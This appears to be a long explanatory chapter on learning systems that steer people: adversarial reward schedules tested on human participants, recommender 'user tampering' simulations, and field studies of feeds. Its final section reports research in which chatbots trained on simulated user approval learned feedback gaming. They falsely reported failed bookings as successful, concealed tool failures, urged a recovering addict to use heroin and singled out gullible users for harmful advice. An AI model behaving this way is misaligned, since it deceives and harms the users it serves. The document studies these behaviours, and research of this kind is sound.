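In one simulation, the robot chases a hidden target around a circle. The target moves one way if the robot ends an interaction inside the circle and the other way if it ends outside. A version of the robot that maximised only the current interaction's return learned to reach the target accurately every time. The full version, which maximised return across interactions, learned to stop short of the target or overshoot it. This kept the target near the robot's starting point, so the robot had less distance to travel.

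Xie and colleagues then had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last stopped the puck. A blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of shots, an ordinary model-free learner stopped 44%, and the learner with the strategy model stopped 91%. The blocker also got a bonus for stopping shots on the left. Since the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, it could shoot left at most half the time. The full version got it to shoot left 41% of the time, while against the short-sighted version it shot left, middle and right equally often. Both versions had the same kind of model of the striker, so the steering came from the full version's longer horizon.

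The planned test on people failed because the steering policy blocked shots with the edge of its paddle, which worked against a precise robot but not against humans, who shoot less accurately. Xie and colleagues instead tested the short-sighted version against one expert human player. It blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 of 40 for the ordinary learner. This is evidence that the robot could anticipate a person, but it doesn't show that the robot could steer one.

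### Steering people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested steering on several hundred people. They first recorded people doing a task under normal conditions and trained a recurrent network to predict each person's next choice. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first one. Finally, they used the adversary on new people.

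The adversary learned by model-free methods, but it trained on a model of people rather than on people. Dezfouli and colleagues considered training it directly on people unfeasible, because people are slow and the adversary needs many trials. For the simplest task, they tried up to 900,000 training iterations. Even at one human choice per iteration, that would require 9,000 people making 100 choices each.

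In that task, each person repeatedly chooses between two squares on a screen and sees a smiling face (worth one cent) or a sad one. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares will pay if chosen. It tries to get the person to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It can't just make the target pay more, because it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session.

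The fitted network learned from the data of 484 people in an earlier study, Dan and Loewenstein (2019), *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. The adversary got the network to choose the target 76.4% of the time, and it got 157 new people to choose the target 70% of the time. An even split would be 50%, so the adversary kept about three quarters of its effect when it moved from the model to real people.

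The adversary did this by timing the rewards. It placed rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. If a person has an 80% chance of choosing the target whenever the adversary assigns a reward to either square, they will find, on average, 20 of the target's 25 rewards but only 5 of the other square's 25. Once a person had settled on the target, the adversary rewarded it less often to save rewards, then more often again if the person strayed. It also exploited some people's habit of switching back after one unrewarded try of the other square, by putting a reward there just after they had left.

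During the test, the fitted network received the person's choices and used them to update its ten-number memory vector. The adversary saw only that vector, the network's prediction of the next choice, the trial number and how many rewards it had already assigned. It could not observe what the person expected from each square, so it used the memory vector as a substitute.

Dezfouli and colleagues used two further tasks, one of which gave the adversary much less to go on:

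| Task | What the adversary chose | What it saw of the person | People behind the model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | Which squares would pay | A running summary of past choices | 484 | 157 | 70% chose the target, against an even 50% |
| Go/no-go | The order of the signals | Nothing | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust game | How much money to return | A running summary and the latest investment | 232 | 209 and 155 | Higher earnings, or a fairer split, than with random repayments |

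In the go/no-go task, people press a key for a common signal and hold back for a rare one, which makes up 10% of 350 trials. The adversary could only rearrange the signals, and its only inputs were the trial number and how many of each signal it had used. People still made about two more errors than with a random order. This experiment comes closest to controlling a variable without seeing it, but part of the effect may not be control. People in the original data already made more mistakes late in the task, and the adversary moved rare signals towards the end, where attention was likely to lapse anyway. It couldn't put all of them there, since a run of rare signals would have made people alert again.

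The trust game is nearly the sales example with real people. In each of ten rounds, a person receives 20 units and may invest some of them. The experimenters triple the investment and pass it to the adversary, which chooses how much to return. In the original data, people who got more back in one round tended to invest more in the next. An adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained to maximise its own earnings began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage them to invest more. Across 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

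A second adversary learned to make the two players' totals as equal as possible, and it also built trust first. If a person invests x units, they keep 20 − x and the adversary receives 3x. The two can finish the round equal only if x is at least 5, because below that 3x is less than 20 − x and the person finishes ahead even if the adversary repays nothing. The adversary therefore had a reason to raise investment before trying to equalize the totals. Among the 155 people who played against it, the gap between the two players was significantly smaller than with random repayments.

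Judged by the four marks, the self-interested adversary comes close to manipulation. It had an incentive and reliably acted on it, people didn't know its goal, and it kept money that a fair partner would have returned. The fair adversary used the same means, so whether it manipulated people depends on whether being unknowingly steered into a fair deal is a harm. It is hard to see any harm in the two-squares task, because both squares offered the same total of 25 cents.

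### Learning to influence from other people's games

A learner ordinarily has to try a behaviour before reward can teach it. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) avoided this by using offline reinforcement learning, which works from a fixed record of past behaviour without any new trials. Their records came from pairs of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and have to deliver soup.

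The first experiment used recordings of 25 long games and changed the rewards afterwards. In one version, a soup counted double if the human partner delivered it. The agent learned to put a plate on the counter next to its partner and walk away. In one of the games, the partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. No player in the recordings had done this on purpose, but some had put down a plate by mistake, and others had picked up a plate that happened to be nearby.

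The learner joined the two halves by bootstrapping. It gave a high value to "plate next to the partner" because of what followed in some games, and passed that value back to the action of putting a plate there. Bootstrapping can make a learner miss an action's effect on a hidden variable, as in the two-state game, but here the learner could see the plate that linked the halves.

In a second experiment, the hidden state was the partner's strategy. Soups made only of tomatoes counted double, but the human partner didn't know this. The agent learned to block the onions until its partner went for tomatoes, and then returned to its own work. Agents given recent history did much better than agents that saw only the current scene. An agent that also learned a compressed summary of the partner's strategy did best, although it had no more information than the agents given history alone. The agent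 could therefore influence its partner without explicitly representing the partner's strategy, though doing so helped.

To check that the gains came from changes in the human, Hong and colleagues also paired the agents with a program that always fetched onions and couldn't be influenced. All the agents then scored about the same. This control makes the result more convincing, though the sample was small, with only ten people who each played repeatedly. The agent's scores with people also rose between the beginning and the end of a game, but some of that could be the people getting better at cooking.

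### When changing the mind is the purpose

The purpose of a teaching program is to change a student's hidden mental state. Carroll and colleagues argue against proposals to treat all intentional influence as manipulation, using the example of reinforcement learners that choose the order of mathematics exercises. Such a tutor has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't change their beliefs. Students can also agree in advance to being influenced, which people playing against Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary could not do.

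A student's knowledge is hidden, like a customer's trust. The tutor sees only the student's answers, which can be lucky guesses or slips. How the tutor affects the student's knowledge depends on which answers it is rewarded for. Suppose a student who lacks a skill does two exercises and then takes a one-question test. An easy exercise teaches nothing, and the student gets it right 90% of the time. A hard exercise teaches the skill with probability 0.4. The student gets hard questions, including the test question, right 20% of the time without the skill and 90% of the time with it.

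| Tutor sets | Expected correct exercises | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|---|
| Two easy exercises | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| Two hard exercises | 0.68 | 0.65 |

A tutor rewarded for correct exercises learns to set easy ones, and the student learns nothing. The same algorithm learns to teach when it is rewarded for the student's test score instead, and it doesn't need a concept of knowledge in either case. Test scores are still only a proxy for learning, since a tutor could also raise them by drilling the kind of question that appears on the test. Checking whether a tutor has taught anything would require assigning students at random to the tutor or to a fixed order of exercises, then giving both groups an exam that wasn't used in training.

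*Deep mechanism design* discusses using the same approach to learn social and economic policies that benefit people, with models of how people respond. It warns that people may change their behaviour to influence the policy if they know it will be trained on that behaviour.

### How far the results carry over

None of these experiments trained a learner by trial and error directly on people. Lu and colleagues trained theirs on programs, Xie and colleagues on a robot, Dezfouli and colleagues on a model of people, and Hong and colleagues on recordings. The experiments that tested learned policies on people show that such policies can steer them without access to their thoughts. They don't show how much a purely model-free learner would learn to steer people in the field.

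The effects would probably be smaller outside the laboratory. Participants had no long-standing preference for either square and little reason to think hard about a choice worth one cent. The adversary also controlled every reward in the task, whereas a shop or a news feed is only one of many influences on a person. Dezfouli and colleagues measured choices only during the task, so the 70% figure isn't evidence of a lasting change in what people want or believe. Tests of lasting change have mostly used simulated media users, and the evidence on beliefs comes from studies of persuasion by language models.

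People may also resist such a learner once they know about it. *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity* describes experiments in which people played against a program that predicted their moves. When they realised this, their play became less predictable, and some started to predict the program instead, though others stayed predictable. A policy that works covertly may therefore lose much of its effect when people find out about it.

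Steering also depends on having data from the kind of learner being steered. Dezfouli and colleagues built another adversary to exploit Q-learning programs. It got those programs to choose the target about 73% of the time, but the model of human choices only 58% of the time. The adversary built for humans got Q-learning programs to choose the target no more than 55% of the time. The researchers also warn that their model of people may be unreliable in situations that its training data didn't cover.

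Other features of the laboratory probably made steering harder than it would be in commercial use. The adversary had to offer equal rewards on both sides, had one short session with each person, and never learned from the people it was tested on. A commercial system doesn't have to balance its rewards this way, can deal with the same person for years, and can keep training on the results. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, notes that billions of people use systems that control reward delivery every day. It reanalyses how adversarial reward schedules steer choices, using networks with only four hidden units, and proposes an audit to detect such schedules. Such an audit would examine the pattern of rewards, so it could work even if the system contained no recognisable plan.

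## Do recommender systems change what their users want?

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or songs to show each user, and its designers usually measure its success in clicks, likes or viewing time. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell claimed that algorithms designed to maximise clicks on social media learn to change people's preferences as well as find items they already like, because it is easier to predict what a more predictable user will click on. He argued that the algorithms push users towards political extremes because people with extreme views tend to be more predictable. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

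A recommender system could in principle learn to change what its users want, since a user's opinions are a hidden variable that recommendations may shift and that may affect later clicks. Russell's claim that this is already happening is more controversial. One objection is that making people more predictable is hard. Any gain from doing so might be too small for today's algorithms to detect amid the noise, and would be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. It is also unclear what counts as a change in preferences. If a system introduces someone to a new channel, they may click on many of its later videos, but perhaps they always wanted such videos and didn't know where to find them.

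Vendrov and Nixon, who share Russell's concern, listed political radicalization among the side effects of recommender systems in an essay urging more work on them. In a note added in 2021, they conceded that the evidence of concrete harms directly due to recommenders was "quite weak and speculative".

### A variable outside the recommender's state

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) defines user tampering as a recommender changing its users' opinions or preferences to increase their later engagement.

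Engineers who apply reinforcement learning to recommendation usually treat the problem as an MDP whose state summarises the user's recent behaviour, such as their clicks in each category over the last day. Kasirzadeh and Evans give an example of what this summary misses. Two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a variable, θ, for the interests that a user's clicks don't reveal. With θ included, the problem is a POMDP, even if the engineers treat it as an MDP.

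They then draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show which variables can affect which others. One arrow runs from each recommendation to the user's later interests, because what people read can change what interests them. Another runs from those interests to later clicks, which determine the reward. According to Everitt and colleagues, who developed the technique, there can be an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if a path runs from the agent's decision through that variable to the reward. The user's interests, θ, lie on such a path.

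The diagram shows which influences are possible but not how strong they are, so we can't tell from it whether changing a user's interests would earn more reward than catering to them. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore distinguish between tampering that is learnable and tampering that a system exploits. Tampering is learnable if the system can discover during training that its recommendations affect later clicks by changing the user's interests, and it is exploited if the trained policy actually tampers. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that tampering is learnable in nearly all the leading designs based on reinforcement learning, because these designs use reinforcement learning in order to look ahead, and looking ahead makes tampering learnable.

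### A simulated political feed

To test whether a learner would exploit tampering, they simulated users who each receive 30 posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The users come in five types:

| User type | Clicks on left-wing posts | Clicks on centrist posts | Clicks on right-wing posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
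| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, that user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts rises by 1% to 10% of its current value (5.5% on average), up to a maximum probability of 75%. Right-wing users respond to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists don't change.

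An experiment by Bail and colleagues (2018) inspired this rule. They paid Twitter users to follow an account that shared opposing political views for a month. Republicans became substantially more conservative, while Democrats became slightly more liberal, though the Democrats' change was not statistically significant. The experiment measured attitudes after a month, so it offers little guide to how one post affects the next click. The simulation therefore tests whether a learner would take advantage of users who respond this way, and isn't evidence that feeds polarise people.

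The learner used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999 and got a reward of 1 for each click. Its only inputs were the number of posts it had shown from each source and how many of them the user had clicked on. After training it, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each type of user.

With left-wing users, the learner spent roughly the first quarter of the episode showing left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts and collected the extra clicks. With right-wing users it did the reverse, and with centrists it roughly followed their existing tastes. The same three phases appeared with user profiles it had not seen in training, and whenever Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

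One-step Q-learning can miss an action's effect on a hidden variable, but here the learner's observations included the number of opposing posts it had already shown, which is a record of what it had done to θ. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose this form of Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy, but the proof assumes that the learner sees the full state. Two users with the same counts can have different interests, like Alice and Bob, so the learned policy may not be the best one available.

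### What polarising users earned

Kasirzadeh and Evans plotted the rewards without listing the values, but they report that a crude baseline earned about as much as the learner. The baseline picks sources at random for the first ten posts, then always picks the source with the highest click rate so far. They conclude that a policy can earn about as much without exploiting tampering, which they think makes it more worrying that the learner kept arriving at an unsafe policy.

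The rules of the simulation may also help explain the similar totals. The table gives approximate expected clicks for a strong-left user, calculated from those rules by assuming that every opposing post raises the click probability by exactly 5.5%. "Testing" means four left-wing and three centrist posts.

| Policy | Expected clicks from 30 posts |
|---|---|
| Random throughout | 7.3 |
| 7 posts of testing, then 23 left-wing | 11.1 |
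| 10 random, then 20 left-wing | 11.7 |
| 7 posts of testing, 8 right-wing, then 15 left-wing | 11.9 |
| 30 left-wing | 12.0 |
| 11 right-wing, then 19 left-wing | 14.8 |

The third row is the baseline at its best, and the fourth resembles the learned policy. During its random phase, the baseline shows about three right-wing posts by chance, which raises the user's clicks on left-wing posts by about 20% for the rest of the episode. The baseline therefore also polarises users, although it hasn't learned to. Its high score isn't evidence that a recommender could do as well without changing users' opinions.

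These sums partly support the objection that a system gains more by catering to people's tastes than by changing them. If the system already knows that the user is on the left, catering to that raises the total from 7.3 to 12.0, and polarising the user adds at most another 2.8. If the system has to find out first, polarising adds only about 0.8. However, the learner can get both gains.

Noise is a weaker objection for a large platform. The number of clicks in an episode has a standard deviation of about 2.7. By the same sample-size formula as before, detecting a gain of 0.8 clicks takes about 180 episodes of each kind. Detecting a gain one hundredth as large would take about 1.8 million of each, or about four days on a platform with a million sessions a day.

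How long the effect lasts and how much the learner discounts future clicks matter more. Showing a strong-left user a right-wing post loses 0.3 clicks on average, since the user clicks on 10% of right-wing posts and 40% of left-wing posts. Suppose the feed has no end and the post permanently raises the user's clicks on left-wing posts by a fraction x. The discounted later gain is then 0.4x · γ/(1 − γ) clicks. To make up for the loss, x must exceed 8.3% at γ = 0.9, 0.76% at γ = 0.99 and 0.075% at γ = 0.999. If the effect halves every ten posts instead of lasting, the threshold at γ = 0.999 rises to about 5%.

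### A simulated news feed that predicts clicks

Before this, Krueger and colleagues had simulated a news feed whose recommender doesn't plan ahead. It is a small neural network trained to predict which article a user will click on. They built the drift into the simulation, so putting an article at the top of a user's feed always increases that type of user's interest in the topic. Users also visit more or less often depending on how much the top article interests them.

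They compared ordinary training with population-based training, the selection procedure that had led myopic learners to cooperate in the two-state game. Here they applied it to 20 recommenders every ten steps. With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster.

More accurate recommenders might cause more drift because they are better at showing people what they like. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Population-based training was associated with less drift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more drift above it. They interpret this as a sign that only fairly strong learners can discover the incentive. The comparison is imperfect because drift also makes users easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a result of drift.

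In most runs, a single type of user came to dominate the platform within a few hundred steps. A feed can therefore seem to have made its users more extreme when it has only driven the less extreme ones away. To find out whether the feed has changed anyone's mind, researchers need to follow the same people over time, including those who leave.

### How people's tastes respond

Both simulations depend on an assumption about how content changes people. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should take such assumptions from experimental psychology, and models three well-known effects.

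Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. In an experiment with pictures of invented products, each further exposure to a product shape raised its rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In the model, this effect moves a user's preferences a fixed fraction of the way towards each item the system shows. Under operant conditioning, the user comes to like a kind of content more if it is better than expected and less if it is worse. Under hedonic adaptation, enjoyment returns to a baseline. In one study, people's liking for a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into it.

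If someone dislikes sport and the feed keeps showing it, mere exposure predicts that they will come to like it, while hedonic adaptation predicts that they will go back to disliking it whatever the feed shows. If hedonic adaptation holds, a recommender would gain little from changing people's tastes, as in the fading example above. Curmei and colleagues don't claim that their formulas fit the users of any real platform. They also cite audits in which researchers found that real recommenders lacked the strong polarisation that theoretical models predict, and one in which recommended content was more diverse than what people consumed on their own.

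### How far ahead deployed systems look

Large platforms have used reinforcement learning on their users since at least 2018. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes Facebook's system for training reinforcement learners, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the paper the clearest public account of the infrastructure they need. One of these learners decides whether to send or drop each push notification. It uses a deep form of Q-learning, with rewards for activity on Facebook and a penalty for each notification sent. Gauci and colleagues replaced Facebook's earlier system, which predicted immediate responses such as clicks, because it missed the long-term value of sending a notification.

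They give no discount factor, so it isn't clear how far ahead the learner looked. A related learner, which sent notifications to people who manage Facebook pages, trained on data covering several weeks. It was meant to find page managers whom notifications would help to stay active in the long run. But both learners could only send or drop notifications that other software had produced. Facebook also adjusted the push-notification learner's threshold to keep its behaviour in line with the previous system's, so it couldn't send far more notifications.

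Before training a learner, Horizon's software checks whether reinforcement learning suits the problem. It looks for a feature of the state that depends on the system's actions and also predicts reward. If there is none, an algorithm that looks only one step ahead is enough. The check covers only features that Facebook records, but it effectively tests two of the conditions for control, that the system can change something about the user and that this affects reward.

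In a live test of push notifications, the new learner did no better than the old system at first but soon outperformed it. Gauci and colleagues attribute the improvement to the learner's daily retraining on data it had generated itself. Users may also have been forming new habits in response to the notifications, and the published curve doesn't show which effect caused the improvement.

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a learner that chose which videos YouTube recommended. It was trained on records of what earlier versions had recommended, with rewards added up over 4 to 10 hours. A video could therefore get credit for further viewing that evening, but not for changing someone's opinions in a way that led them to watch more the following week.

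The Chinese video platform Kuaishou used a longer time horizon. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) trained a learner to minimise the time until users next open the app. It doesn't discount within a session, and it multiplies later waiting times by 0.95 for each session of delay, so a session 14 visits away counts about half as much as the present one. For someone who opens the app twice a day, 14 visits take a week.

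Eight models predict how the user will respond to each video, such as how long they will watch and whether they will like it or comment. The learner only sets the weight of each prediction, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted scores. This gives it less precise control than the learner in the simulated political feed had. It could favour videos that provoke comments, but it has no weight for political slant.

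In a live test against a standard method of tuning the weights, people opened the app 0.45% more often and the number of daily users rose by 0.2%. These differences took about 100 days to develop. Looking further ahead also brought simulated users back sooner. In a simulator that Cai and colleagues built from Kuaishou data, users returned after 1.96 days on average with a basic version of the learner at γ = 0.9, compared with 2.00 days at γ = 0. The learner clearly changed what real people did, but it is harder to tell whether it changed what they wanted, because people may also come back more often when a feed serves their existing tastes better.

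More recent systems don't necessarily look further ahead. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) write that designers still typically optimise recommenders for immediate feedback such as clicks. Two deployed systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, use reinforcement learning, but according to Matveev and colleagues it only aligns their recommendations with a model that scores them, and doesn't optimise long-term reward. In a variant of OneRec built on a language model, reinforcement learning mostly trains the model to predict the user's next interaction through reasoning.

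Matveev and colleagues' own learner recommends music and has a discount factor of 0.9 per track. It counts no rewards after a session ends, and they tested it only on recorded data. In the political example, a learner with that discount factor would gain from showing an opposing post only if the post permanently raised later clicks by more than 8.3%.

Judging by these accounts, deployed recommenders mostly optimize for outcomes hours or days ahead, if they look ahead at all. But a system with a one-step objective can still favor long-term outcomes. The model that scores recommendations may predict whether users will return, in which case a recommender that only follows the scores would still be pursuing a long-term goal. Companies also choose between versions of a recommender with A/B tests, which give different versions to random groups of users. A company that runs these tests for months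 and keeps the version with the best retention is doing by hand much the same thing as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. It could end up with a recommender that changes its users even if no single version learned to do so.

### Do feeds change attitudes?

Recent field experiments have tested whether recommendations affect political attitudes at all, and the effects range from undetectable to modest.

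Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a YouTube-like site that showed real YouTube videos. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they altered YouTube's recommendations so that some participants got a balanced choice and others a slanted one. Even heavy slanting had little effect on participants' policy views. But exposure was brief, and the researchers acknowledge that academic experiments can't detect very small effects. As the calculations above show, a learner with a long horizon could gain reward from effects that small if they lasted.

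In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) rearranged the feeds of 1,256 people on the social network X for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, without the company's involvement. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers' software moved these posts up or down. Participants' feelings towards the other party shifted by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when they saw fewer of these posts and colder when they saw more.

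*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment on X's own algorithm. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their opinions on several current issues became more conservative. Hostility between parties and party allegiance didn't change significantly. Switching the other way had no comparable effect on opinions. The researchers suggest this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they left the algorithmic feed.

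This last finding matters because a follow lasts, as does any engagement it brings, so a learner with a long horizon would have an incentive to encourage follows. However, the platform can see the list of followed accounts, so it isn't hidden state, and a system could learn to lengthen it without affecting anyone's opinions.

### Telling learned influence from side effects

None of these experiments shows that an algorithm learned to change people's minds because doing so increased engagement. In the YouTube and re-ranking experiments, the researchers chose the slant. In the experiment on X, the company's algorithm raised engagement and also shifted opinions, but it might have done so by promoting posts that people were already inclined to react to, with the change in opinion as a side effect. It might have raised engagement just as much if users' opinions had stayed fixed.

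A platform could distinguish these explanations by training two recommenders on the same data, one to maximise the next click and the other to maximise engagement over several months. It would randomly assign users to one of them and survey their opinions outside the app, including those of people who stopped using it. If only the second recommender shifted opinions, its longer horizon would be the likely cause. The platform would also have to avoid choosing between versions of the first recommender by their long-term results, since that could make it less myopic than intended.

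It would then need to check that the shift in opinion raised engagement. One sign would be that the second recommender loses clicks early on, as the learner in the political simulation did when it showed left-wing users right-wing posts. A stronger test would be to show both groups the same posts afterwards. If the shift raised engagement, users of the second recommender should click more, particularly on posts that match their new views.

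Finally, the platform could retrain the second recommender on simulated users who have the same tastes but whose opinions never change. If the behaviour disappears, the recommender had learned it because users' opinions respond to recommendations. If it remains, the change in opinion was probably a side effect of something else that increases engagement.

Kuaishou's comparison of γ = 0 with γ = 0.9 resembles the start of this test, but it used simulated users and measured how soon they came back rather than what they believed. Platforms already have much of the other data the test needs. Horizon, for example, records each action, the probability with which the system chose it, and the metrics it uses to calculate the reward during training. Such records don't include the hidden variable, so a platform would still have to ask its users what they think.

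## What do language models learn when trained on human approval?

A recommender has to learn from clicks how its posts affect people. A language model can already write a comforting lie when reinforcement learning begins, because developers first train it to predict an enormous amount of human writing, including flattery, excuses and sales talk. Reinforcement learning can then make such replies more common without having to discover them by trial and error.

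OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a typical procedure, in which developers train a pretrained model further on examples of good responses and then apply reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from human raters or from a second model that predicts their judgements. The training algorithm is usually model-free, but the language model may well have learned during pretraining how replies affect readers.

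Here the hidden variable is what the user or rater believes and feels. It can affect reward sooner than trust did in the sales example, where advice increased reward one step later, because a reply may change what a person believes before they rate it. A learner therefore has an incentive to change beliefs even if it maximises only the immediate rating, so shortening its horizon would not remove that incentive.

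### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. No real people took part. The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Another language model wrote about 130,000 opening situations in four settings:

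| Setting | The simulated user | What tends to earn good ratings | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a harmful habit | Encouragement | 1 |
| Booking assistance | Wants a booking, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | News that the booking succeeded | 2 |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful | The user doing it and enjoying it | 2 |
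| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion while asking a question | Strong agreement | 1 |

A language model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth as "thumbs down". An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, and the next round used the updated chatbot. Williams and colleagues chose KTO because it can learn from separate good and bad examples, like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that companies receive. RLHF normally needs comparisons between two replies to the same prompt.

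This selection can amplify a rare behaviour quickly. Most runs used 160 conversations per environment in each round, ten of which became positive examples. Suppose the original chatbot lies about a failed booking once in 100 conversations, and every lie gets a top rating. Lies would then make up about 16% of the positive examples.

Before training, the chatbot behaved well apart from some of its action advice. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds in all four settings and became more extreme as training went on. The therapy chatbot encouraged a chef, who had given up heroin after an overdose, to take a small dose before a critic's visit. The action-advice chatbot suggested that a transplant patient could skip a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection. The booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, tried to talk users out of booking, or carried on as if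 it had never used the tool.

Not all of this behavior controls a hidden variable. In therapy talk and political questions, users already had a desire or an opinion, and the conversation ended after one reply. The chatbot learned to match their attitudes, but this isn't evidence that it learned to change them. Williams and colleagues call their finding "feedback gaming" and think "tampering" better describes deeper and more lasting changes in people.

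The booking lies work by changing a belief, and action advice has the same structure as the sales example. The chatbot's first reply affects whether the user goes ahead, and going ahead leads to better ratings later in the conversation. A separate model estimated the probability that the user would act, and the simulation used it to decide at random whether they did. Because increasing a user's hidden inclination to act raised later reward, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks of the harmful action, and many more users went ahead.

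Williams and colleagues also trained chatbots on conversations of up to ten turns. Training became so unstable that these chatbots were not significantly more harmful than the ones trained on one or two turns. The researchers blame their training method, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve.

In a further test, the trained chatbots could write private notes before replying. Some notes were consistent with a strategy for manipulating the user, but more were strained justifications for whatever training had rewarded. Definitions of manipulation that require intent would therefore be hard to apply to much of this behaviour.

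### Singling out the susceptible

Not everyone in a therapy-like conversation rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues created a second kind of user, who rewards good advice, and gave the chatbot a short profile of each user. The profiles described "gameable" users, who reward bad advice, as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful replies while replying appropriately to everyone else.

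In one demonstration, a chatbot received the same message from two versions of a restaurant owner, whose profiles differed only in his character traits. He wrote about losing his temper with his staff and his wife. The chatbot offered to help the independent version explore the causes of his anger, but it told the gullible version that his staff and family were weak and that he should shout at them more.

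Some invented ratings show why so small a minority can matter. Say a gameable user gives 9 for encouragement and 3 for good advice, while other users give 2 and 8. With 2% of users gameable, the average ratings are:

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 2.14 |
| Give everyone good advice | 7.90 |
| Encourage only gameable users | 8.02 |

As with the sales program and its wary customers, telling users apart raises the average rating no matter how few of them are gameable. The gain is only 0.12 points, so someone watching the overall rating would hardly notice that anything had changed.

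The word "gullible" in a profile might have given the chatbot an unfair hint, so the researchers replaced it with other clues in follow-up experiments where half the users were gameable. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster from this clue than from the character descriptions, possibly because its safety training made it more careful with people described as gullible. Liking red has no natural connection with rewarding bad advice, but the chatbot could learn the connection from ratings alone, without representing why those users were different.

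In the hardest versions, the opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, so the chatbot had to rely partly or wholly on how the user responded to its first reply. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. Williams and colleagues expect these figures to depend on how common gameable users are. With the invented ratings above, encouragement has the higher expected rating only if the user is more than 50% likely to be gameable, and reaching that probability takes much stronger evidence when only 2% of users are gameable.

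Paid raters are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. It can still learn whatever raises raters' approval on average.

### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

The researchers tried two ways to prevent the harmful behaviour. One was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training, but this had little effect in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

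The other approach was to filter the conversations before training on them. A larger model, GPT-4o-mini, checked each conversation and vetoed those it classified as harmful. Williams and colleagues tried versions with a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm, and another that used the vetoed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

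In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies but led to behavior that was harder to detect. One user was considering a film festival pass but worried that the subtitles would be tiring. When the booking tool failed, the chatbot trained without a filter invented dates and a price. The chatbot trained with a filter agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested watching a shorter film or a trailer first. The user might take this for sensible advice and never learn that the tool had failed.

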